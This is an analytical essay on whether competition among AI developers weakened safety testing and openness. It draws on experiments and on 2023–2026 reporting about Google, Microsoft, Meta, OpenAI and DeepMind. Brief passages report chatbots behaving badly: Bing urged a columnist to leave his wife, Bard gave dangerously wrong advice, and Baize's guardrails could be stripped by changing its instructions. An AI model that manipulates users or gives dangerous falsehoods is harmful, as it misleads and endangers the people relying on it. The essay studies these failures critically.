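Fernández Domingos and Han ran simulations to see whether a player benefits from reacting to a rival. The simulated players tend to imitate successful ones, as in *To regulate or not*, but occasionally switch strategy at random. Three of the four strategies also appear in that earlier model: Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe, which opens with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. The fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

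When earnings strongly influence which strategies players adopt, Always Unsafe dominates under the 10% cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe under the 60% cap, and Conditionally Safe under the 90% cap.

Always Safe does badly under all three caps. It can lose even to an opponent who is nearly always safe, because one who opens with a single Unsafe move and then copies its Safe moves finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, that Unsafe move carries a 10% risk of a setback and wins the whole prize instead of half. Many earlier race models left out this strategy, so including it is useful.

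Conditionally Safe succeeds under the 90% cap partly because of an artificial rule that spares the loser from the setback. Against a player who always chooses Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the race and avoids the setback. A real company that developed a model carelessly would still face the consequences if it finished second.

The simulation is only a limited test of the explanation, because the researchers chose the four strategies after seeing how participants behaved. When simulated players strongly imitate success, it predicts almost no Unsafe play under the 90% cap, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. The version that fits best adds so much noise that a player who compares strategies adopts one that earns 50 units more only about 62% of the time, against 50% for one that earns the same. The model did predict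 a clearer difference at lower caps before the researchers ran the races with the 10% cap. The averages moved in that direction, but the differences in dates and nationalities could also explain that.

### Earlier contests and patent races

Other economists have varied competition directly. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 Norwegian students 100 units in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of them on a lottery. The lottery had a 20% chance of paying four times the stake, or ten times in one version, and the student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize.

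The best strategy was to bet nothing. In a group of four, a student who bet less than the other three won whenever all three lost their bets, which would happen 51% of the time. Yet students bet an average of 18 units in groups of two and 37 in groups of four. The average rose to about 50 when students in groups of four also learned the winner's total after each round. Higher winning totals led to higher bets in the next round. Because the bets did not improve anyone's chance of winning, Eriksen and Kvaløy attribute the increase to competition itself. They suspect people follow a rule of thumb that winners take risks.

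*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests between two players with contests between eight, and varied how strongly performance determined who won. Players were especially inclined to take risks when there were eight of them and performance counted for more. This is better evidence that competition causes risk-taking than anything in the AI race experiment, although the task has much less in common with developing technology.

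Research on position in a contest gives some conditional support to the idea that followers gamble. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) found that risk-taking in two-person contests depended on the size of the lead and on whether the players' risky choices tended to succeed or fail together. A leader can protect the lead by playing safe if the outcomes are independent, but if they are correlated, the leader may do better to copy a follower's gamble, since both then gain or lose and the lead survives. By the same reasoning, a leading lab might match a rival's risky decision even if it would not have made that decision first.

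Professionals competing for large rewards show a similar pattern. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those further back took less. Gürtler, Struth and Thon report in *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022) that data on professional biathletes fit their model, in which people take more risk when they have more competitors and when the competition is closer.

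Patent race experiments measure how much players invest in research, not how safely they do it, and they often find that players who fall behind invest less. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001, journal version 2002), leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, contrary to the theory it tested. Kassab and Xie, in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), found that tied players invested most and followers least. They also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made tied firms invest more and firms that were behind invest less.

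These results are consistent with the AI race experiment because the games have different payoffs. Followers in a patent race pay for extra effort and may get nothing back. In the AI race game, an Unsafe move made followers faster and immediately earned them more, and they faced no setback if they lost. A trailing lab's decision to cut testing may therefore depend on whether the cut saves money immediately and whether a failure would hurt the lab even if it never caught up.

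### An experiment that would isolate competition

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because every participant had one rival and the same prize for finishing ahead. The results cannot show how much Unsafe play there would have been without competition, and some participants may have chosen Unsafe simply for the extra 1.4 units.

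The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, so the results also cannot show how people behave when a failure harms others. They might take more risks because the harm would fall on others, or fewer because they do not want to hurt anyone.

The players were individuals in a 20-minute online study with a maximum bonus of £5. An AI lab's board, regulators and concern for its reputation could restrain it, but groups are not always more cautious than individuals. Nieboer (2013), in *Risk taking in diverse groups*, found that groups who discussed a decision face to face took more risk than individuals. Employees' accounts of how their labs reacted to rivals are therefore more direct evidence about companies, although these accounts also have weaknesses.

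A better experiment would randomly assign participants to three versions of the game during the same period. One group would play the existing race against a rival. Another would have the same rival and information, but each player would receive 50 units at the end regardless of who was ahead. Comparing these groups would show the effect of rewarding first place. In all versions, the setback would have to apply to every player, not only winners, because otherwise removing the contest would also change who faced the risk.

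Members of the third group would play alone. Their chance of winning the prize with a given number of Unsafe moves would match the odds observed in the first group, so they would have the same financial reason to hurry but no opponent. In *Competition and Incentives*, Schmidt, Fey and Thoma (2017) similarly varied the number of competitors while keeping the financial reward for effort constant. They found that people worked harder with competitors than without.

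To measure how participants react to a rival, the experimenters could also pair some of them with a computer whose Unsafe moves had been chosen at random. Participants' earlier choices could not have influenced those moves, so any difference in the next round would be a response to the rival. Other versions could make a setback cost a third person money, or have teams play repeatedly under names that later opponents would recognize.

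## What researchers, employees and company documents reported in 2023

In Interconnects' *Behind the curtain* (2023), Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, described working in AI a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies and research groups were announcing models or products almost every day. Everyone he knew in the field had reacted to ChatGPT, and people were changing careers, abandoning projects and trying to start companies. Graduate students were competing with venture-backed firms, and established academics were ready to leave for industry. Lambert alternated between feeling more motivated than ever and being close to burnout.

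Lambert blamed an urge to "be the first or be the best", and saw openness as a third way for a project to stand out. When a competitor released something, people at established companies asked why it had not been theirs. Researchers who could choose their own topics had to find one that was important and feasible, and that nobody else would finish first. Lambert thought these pressures favoured work that drew clicks over thorough engineering and documentation. He attributed the race purely to commercial incentives, but by his own account it also affected students with nothing to sell, so prestige probably mattered too.

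Lambert could describe the mood well because he was competing too. He wondered how to balance releasing the best model soon against building the tools for better ones later. He knew less about other teams. His claim that "surely many projects" ended or changed course after each rival release was a guess, and he gave no examples. Researchers had also lost ideas to faster teams before ChatGPT, and a team that drops a project because someone else has finished it may avoid wasted work.

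### Four chat models and their tests

Lambert wrote that evaluation had generally been sacrificed for speed with Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Baize, four chat models that appeared between mid-March and early April 2023. He expected their documentation to improve, but thought conference reviewers should mostly ignore claims about the models until it did.

All four teams, mainly from universities, started from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had released to researchers in February. LLaMA could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. The teams therefore trained it further on answers from OpenAI's models, which was quick and cost a few hundred dollars.

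*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Stanford University's model of that name on 13 March. Five student authors blindly compared its answers with those of the OpenAI model that had supplied its training examples, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true share of wins could plausibly be between about 43% and 58%, and five people who helped build a model are not typical users. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary. They reported that Alpaca often made up facts, such as the wrong capital for Tanzania. They also said they had not designed adequate safety measures, so they restricted the model to academic research. Even so, they opened a public demo with a content filter, then closed it, partly because the filter was inadequate.

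On 30 March, Vicuna's developers, a group of students and academics from five institutions, claimed in the title of LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They added an asterisk and a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". They had asked GPT-4 to score both chatbots' answers to 80 questions, with up to 10 points for each answer. Vicuna received 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, but GPT-4 rated its answer as equal or better on only 45% of the questions. LMSYS acknowledged that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code. Baize's developers later found that GPT-4 also favoured longer answers and whichever answer it read first.

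Researchers at two universities and Microsoft posted their first paper on the Baize model on 3 April. KDnuggets' guide to that release, *Baize* (2023), covers the training method and the model's weaknesses but includes no test scores, though an introductory guide might leave them out. By the summer, Xu, Guo and colleagues had added results for a second version to their paper, *Baize* (2023). The larger model of that version averaged 53.8 on four standard benchmarks, compared with 51.8 for the LLaMA model it was built on. Almost all of the gain came from a benchmark of truthful answers, and the two models were less than two points apart on each of the other three. The paper gave less evidence on safety, showing the model's refusals of two unethical requests and warning that users could remove its guardrails by changing its instructions. Xu and colleagues published it at a peer-reviewed conference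 in December, so at least one project improved its documentation as Lambert had expected.

The most useful evidence on Koala, a model from the University of California, Berkeley, appeared in May. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Koala's lead developer, Xinyang Geng, tested whether models trained on ChatGPT conversations, as Koala was, could match ChatGPT. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and judged roughly 70% of them to be as good or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, models trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations did no better than plain LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style without much of its knowledge. For example, one model wrote a well-organized comparison of two machine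 learning methods that was completely wrong.

These results support Lambert's complaint that the new models needed better evaluation. But adding more raters would not have been enough, because Gudibande and colleagues used many more than the Alpaca team and still got a misleadingly good result. The benchmarks that exposed the problem already existed, and any of the teams could have run them before release.

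It is less clear that competition made the tests thin. Alpaca was the first of the four, so its team had no similar rival to respond to, yet its evaluation was no more thorough than Vicuna's. The team may have hurried because it wanted to be first, but it also had a small budget and invited readers to test the model themselves. LMSYS gave a technical reason for its choice of test, arguing that existing benchmarks might no longer be enough to tell good chatbots apart. The teams also didn't behave entirely like rivals, as Vicuna's developers thanked members of the Alpaca and Koala teams for their advice.

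Weak tests can still add to the pressure on others. When Alpaca came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was stunned by the quality the Stanford team reported for so small a model. According to Gudibande and colleagues, claims of near-equality with ChatGPT spread through the technology industry and led many people to believe that the top companies would soon lose their advantage. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a front-runner that believed an exaggerated claim of this kind could respond by cutting safety.

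### Google's "code red" and the launch of Bard

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" over the threat from competitors. *The New York Times* first reported in January 2023 that the company had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing the possible harms of AI products. In "Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT", published by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* the same month, six current and former employees of Google and Meta described growing pressure to move faster. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

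The green lane was only a proposal, and later reporting gave a better idea of what changed. Bloomberg's April 2023 investigation, which appears in full in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. The workers said Google's leaders had become more willing to take risks and believed the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

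Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, met that December with the responsible innovation group, the staff who uphold the company's AI principles. Google scores each product in several categories to decide whether it is ready for release. Engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, including child safety, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg did not report how Google calculated the scores or what Bard scored, so the remark is evidence of a more relaxed attitude but does not show how much more bias Google would have accepted.

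Many Google employees knew about Bard's faults before the public could use it. In February one of them posted an internal message that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. When Google asked staff to try the chatbot shortly before launch, one called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

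In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking its release. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled them. Two people familiar with the process told *The New York Times* that Gennai had removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks, according to a report reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

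Gennai disputed this account. She told the *Times* that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and listed more risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the longer list to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

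Gennai's replies do not contradict the claim that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready. She disputed whether they had the authority to say so and who made the final decision. The case is stronger evidence that Google gave unfavourable findings less weight than it is evidence of reduced pre-release testing, because staff and reviewers examined Bard before it launched and found serious faults. But employees also told Bloomberg that the speed of development left too little time to study potential harms, and that managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way.

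Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Some believed that Google should release new technology as soon as possible, because public feedback would improve it faster. Before the code red, according to a former employee, Google's own engineers could struggle to get access to the company's most advanced models, and often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure OpenAI had created. Removing internal obstacles such as limited access to models could speed up a company's work without making its products less safe.

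A recording that the *Times* reviewed is the most direct evidence that competition influenced Google's review process. In it, Gennai recalled a meeting after ChatGPT's release between Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council. Walker told them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. According to Gennai, Walker said, "This is the company priority", asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." He also asked them to fast-track AI projects, though some said they would maintain safety standards.

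### Meta's caution and its cost

Meta released its BlenderBot chatbot three months before ChatGPT came out. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a forum in January 2023 that the public had found BlenderBot boring "because it was made safe". For example, BlenderBot would change the subject if a user brought up religion, while ChatGPT would discuss it. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in its first five days.

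If LeCun was right, customers noticed BlenderBot's restrictions and went elsewhere instead of rewarding Meta for being careful. But BlenderBot's caution may not have been the only reason. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, and that the company's advantage came from releasing models and learning from users' feedback. Meta had also released a less cautious tool, Galactica, for summarizing scientific research, but withdrew it in November 2022 after three days of criticism over inaccurate and biased answers.

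After ChatGPT's success, Meta employees circulated internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI, according to one of those employees. Besides checking for danger, the existing process required employees to answer questions about how outsiders might misinterpret their work. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and compliance experts checked products against a 2011 privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Meta could have shortened parts of this process without testing its models any less. Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, said Meta wanted efficient reviews but that its priority was "to make the right decisions".

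### The warnings before Bing

At Microsoft, the warnings and the push to adopt AI both came before ChatGPT. According to the *Times* report, ethicists and other employees wrote in several documents in about May 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. That summer Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October the company moved most members of Ethics and Society, which had been one of its largest technology ethics teams, to other groups.

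ChatGPT's success therefore cannot have started these changes, although it may have sped up what followed. The few people left in Ethics and Society joined daily meetings with the Bing team, which was racing to launch its chatbot. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its responsible AI guidelines. Three people involved in the work said the ethics experts could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people had access to the training data and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. She also said linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

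Within days of the chatbot's launch on 7 February, users found that long conversations could make it behave strangely. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft and OpenAI said that such feedback was one reason for sharing the technology with the public. Just over a week after the launch, Microsoft was considering limiting the length of conversations (Fortune, 2023).

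OpenAI warned Microsoft that Bing could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if it used an early version of GPT-4, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. People who tried the chatbot before its main launch also complained on a Microsoft forum, where one wrote that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor reported that Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, at first said the chatbot, code-named Sydney, had run in several markets for a year without complaints. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

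If Parakhin was right about the year of trials, a lack of testing time does not fully explain Microsoft's mistake. Users had found similar faults in earlier versions, though these may have been quite different from the one it launched, and their complaints had not reached the people in charge. Haste could easily have caused that, but so could poor monitoring of a forum at a large company.

In March 2023, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to "worry about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product in a new field would win in the long term, and that the gap was sometimes only weeks. Executives who share this belief will be very reluctant to spend a few extra weeks on testing, even if the belief is wrong. His reasoning also leaves out harms that a company cannot fix after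 release.

### How far insiders can identify the cause

Employees unhappy with a launch have more reason to call a reporter than those who think the process went well. Many of the sources at Google, Meta and Microsoft were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how close they were to the decisions or whether they had other disputes with their employers. Some of the 18 workers Bloomberg cited may also be among the 15 people behind the *Times* report, since both describe the review of Bard. The company representatives who replied had an interest in defending the launches. The recording of Gennai, the message about Bard and Schillace's email are stronger evidence because they were meant for colleagues, not the press, though reporters chose which parts to publish.

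Several of the problems the sources described predated the chatbot race. More than a dozen of Bloomberg's sources saw the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, as the turning point for ethics work at the company. Google forced out Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In January 2022, Google refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a critical paper under the company's name without substantial changes. Two employees told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews of Google products were voluntary.

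Gebru explained Google's earlier caution differently. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the people who warned of harm had never had much power, and that Google had held back because it saw too little profit to justify risking its reputation. After ChatGPT, she suggested, Google might see a threat to its core business and decide to take the risk. On this view, competition still caused the faster release, but the ethics staff had little influence even before it.

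Cost-cutting could explain some of the staff losses. Technology shares were falling, and in January 2023 Google announced about 12,000 job cuts across the company. Its responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance. Microsoft laid off what remained of Ethics and Society in mid-March, but Crampton said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, linked the cuts at both companies to their focus on winning the race. Companies also cut many jobs unrelated to AI safety, so losses in an ethics team are evidence of competitive pressure only if that team was cut more heavily than comparable ones.

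Google might have released a chatbot even without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. His account needs confirmation, because he was known for believing that LaMDA was sentient and because a Google vice president had spoken that November against letting the public generate text without controls. If his account is correct, competition changed the timing, and perhaps the standards, of a launch Google had already planned.

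The evidence that competition sped up Google's launch is strong. After a rival's success, Google's leaders declared an emergency, told the review council to move faster, and released a public chatbot within four months. The evidence that competition led Google or Microsoft to run fewer tests is weaker, because no source compared the tests of these chatbots with those of similar earlier products.

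### OpenAI's forecasts of its own effect on the race

Section 2.12 of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model on 14 March 2023, used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing among AI developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI was concerned that a release such as GPT-4 could change how other developers behaved, even if the model itself did no harm.

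OpenAI said this risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It had been working on the model and its release plan since early August 2022, and had started some safety tests on earlier versions before then.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their results in forecasting competitions, to predict how changes to GPT-4's launch would affect specific signs of acceleration. These changes included the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with the work on acceleration forecasting.

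The system card does not include the list of signs, the number of forecasters or the size of the effects they predicted. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month delay to slow the field by a week or by several months, or how much they disagreed. OpenAI called its approach experimental. It said it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity may do little when a model has new abilities that are easy to use. It did not name those launches, but ChatGPT fits the description, since it set off a code red at Google even though OpenAI had introduced it as a "research preview".

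In a separate analysis of international effects, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed factors that could speed up development further, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and knowledge passed between scientists.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on the day it published these findings. Waiting another six months would have moved the launch from March to September. The public had already been using an early version through Bing for five weeks, so GPT-4 had begun to affect competitors before the March launch. Later that month, OpenAI released plug-ins that let the model use other companies' software and connect more directly to the internet. Some people feared that the plug-ins would create new ways to cause harm. Platformer, the newsletter that published *The AI industry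 really should slow down a little*, asked OpenAI about this concern and received no reply. Also in March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking labs to pause development of the most advanced systems for six months.

OpenAI said the launch balanced reducing risk, allowing beneficial uses and learning from how people used the model. It did not explain why that balance favoured March over September. In the system card, it quoted its Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did. The promise would typically apply once such a project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, so it did not limit ordinary commercial launches.

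The forecasts were awkward for OpenAI, which makes them more credible than much of what companies say about their own caution. OpenAI told the public that a longer delay would probably reduce a danger it took seriously, and then did not wait longer. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew its launch could make the race worse, but not direct evidence that fear of a rival set the launch date. OpenAI named no competitor as its reason, and waiting would also have postponed income from an expensive model and feedback it valued. The forecasters predicted how the timing of GPT-4 would affect the rest of the field, but OpenAI published no estimate of when it would have released the model without a close competitor.

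## What the record of publication and disclosure shows

### What OpenAI left out of its report on GPT-4

The 98-page technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 contains exam results, benchmark scores and the system card, but very little about how OpenAI built the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 uses the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It also said that it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then refined it with human feedback. It withheld:

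- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the amount of computation it used for training
- how it put the dataset together
- the training method

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and applied both to everything it withheld. It did not explain which details would help a rival, which would help someone dangerous, or what it would have published without competitors. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, also gave both reasons. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, because it made no sense to open-source a technology that would one day be extremely powerful.

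Outsiders cannot tell how much competition and safety each influenced a lab's decision to withhold information, because both usually lead to the same omissions. OpenAI's concept of acceleration risk makes the two even harder to separate, because if a faster race is dangerous, withholding information from rivals is a safety measure that also protects sales. The size of a training run is of little use to a fraudster, who could not afford one, so competition explains withholding it better than fear of everyday misuse does. But a lab could also withhold it for fear that a careless company or a hostile government might catch up.

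Legal risk may have been a third reason. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, doubted that competition and safety were the only motives, since hiding the training data also makes it harder to sue over copyright. Artists had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from an open dataset that people could search for their own work.

OpenAI's secrecy about training methods was a sharper break with custom than its refusal to release the model. Between 2020 and 2022, most companies that built models like GPT-3 kept the finished model, code and data to themselves but published the architecture and training settings. Publishing these details helped them because other researchers trust a result more when they can see how a team got it, and because companies recruit more easily if their staff can earn prestige from published work. OpenAI had followed this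 custom with GPT-3. The volunteer research group EleutherAI based the settings for its GPT-NeoX-20B model on GPT-3's because searching for its own was impractical.

In March 2023 OpenAI judged that the benefits of publishing no longer outweighed the drawbacks. ChatGPT had given it a product worth protecting, but the case for publishing had been weakening even before ChatGPT's release. Models had become more expensive, and both OpenAI and Google had already withheld models over possible misuse.

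### New rules at Google and DeepMind

Google's change of policy is easier to connect to a rival. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. According to a *Washington Post* account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, Dean had previously run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Researchers could now publish their findings only after Google had had the chance to use them in products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes the change partly to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

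The account comes from people familiar with the meeting, so the exact wording of the rule is uncertain, but its design is still some evidence of the motive. Holding a paper back until a product has used the research protects a head start, but it does little to prevent misuse, because a dangerous paper could still be published afterward. Fox Business mentions copyright liability as another possible reason for AI companies to keep research private, but that would not explain why publication had to wait for a product.

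In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved to be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer research "for general use now".

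DeepMind's six-month embargo was long for a field where similar papers can appear days apart, but shorter than formal publication often takes. It therefore mainly deprived DeepMind's researchers of the speed of preprints and the chance to claim an idea first. Rivals could still eventually read any work that passed review.

Researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back research showing that Google's own models performed worse than competitors', as well as research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Suppressing an unfavourable comparison protects Google's reputation but does nothing for public safety. The decision about OpenAI's weaknesses is harder to explain, since publishing them might have helped Google. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid retaliation, or to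 keep attackers from learning of a flaw.

According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. In that reply, it did not dispute the six-month delay. A former researcher gave a broader explanation, telling the *Financial Times* that the company now "cares more about product" and less about releasing results for the public good, a comment repeated in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. But ChatGPT's success was one of the main reasons Google turned toward products.

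Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, warned that DeepMind's publication rules could prevent another project like AlphaFold, its widely used system for predicting protein structures. But the reported embargo applied to generative AI, where Google was competing for customers. If DeepMind delayed papers only in that area, that would be evidence that competition was the reason.

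### Did the rules drive researchers away?

By 2026 DeepMind was losing well-known researchers. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but three years later it made only 18.6% of them. This was the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major lab in any region.

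Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The published figures compare dates several years apart, so they do not show whether departures rose faster after the embargo. The first date also came only months after ChatGPT's release, when much else about the market for AI researchers was about to change.

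Current and former staff told Nolan that people also left because rivals offered large amounts of cash, and because OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. They also said that morale was falling and that staff were frustrated by Google's position in the race. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds that the company was in a dispute with employees over defence contracts and that a new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines.

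The leavers' destinations also suggest that the publication rules were not the main cause of the departures. Of those who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all commercial competitors that keep much of their own work private. Someone who mainly wanted to publish freely would be more likely to choose a university. Dean, who had announced the 2023 restrictions, was among those who left in August 2026, to launch a startup.

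The rules may still have mattered to some people. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The embargo and the shift to product work happened at the same time, so a count of departures cannot separate their effects. A better test would compare researchers whose papers DeepMind delayed with colleagues of similar seniority and pay who published without delay.

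### What the Transparency Index measures

Accounts from insiders cover only a few companies. Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions cover more of the industry in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each edition gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information, such as how much computation it used to train its main model or which outsiders tested the model for risks. Two team members score each indicator separately and settle any disagreement, and the company can then challenge the result.

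The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest. The table shows five large US developers that received scores in every edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
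| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average of these five** | 38 | 50 | 38 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | 37 | 58 | 41 |

*Points out of 100. Some company scores and the five-company averages are calculated from figures in Wan and colleagues.*

These averages do not form a reliable trend. The 2024 edition, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, kept the first edition's 100 indicators but changed how the team collected information. In 2023 the researchers searched for what each company had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. This request accounted for much of that year's rise, because companies used the reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

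In 2025 the team also changed the indicators, keeping only nine as they were, writing 55 new ones and deriving the other 36 from older ones, often with stricter requirements. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company could therefore easily lose points while disclosing as much as before.

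The list of companies changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5 points. Among the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell by about 5 or 6 points, far less than the 17-point drop in the headline figures, and even that fall includes the effect of the stricter indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the findings, mentions the new criteria, but the averages are not enough to support its title.

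Specific disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft's Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report describing which behaviours it allowed and prohibited in Llama 2, but published no such report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy.

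The companies' explanations are more useful than their scores for judging motive. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it was withholding the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave both competitive and safety reasons in its answer about training computation, much as OpenAI had for GPT-4. It said exact figures could reveal its approach to competitors and, together with other details, could help malicious people reverse-engineer its models.

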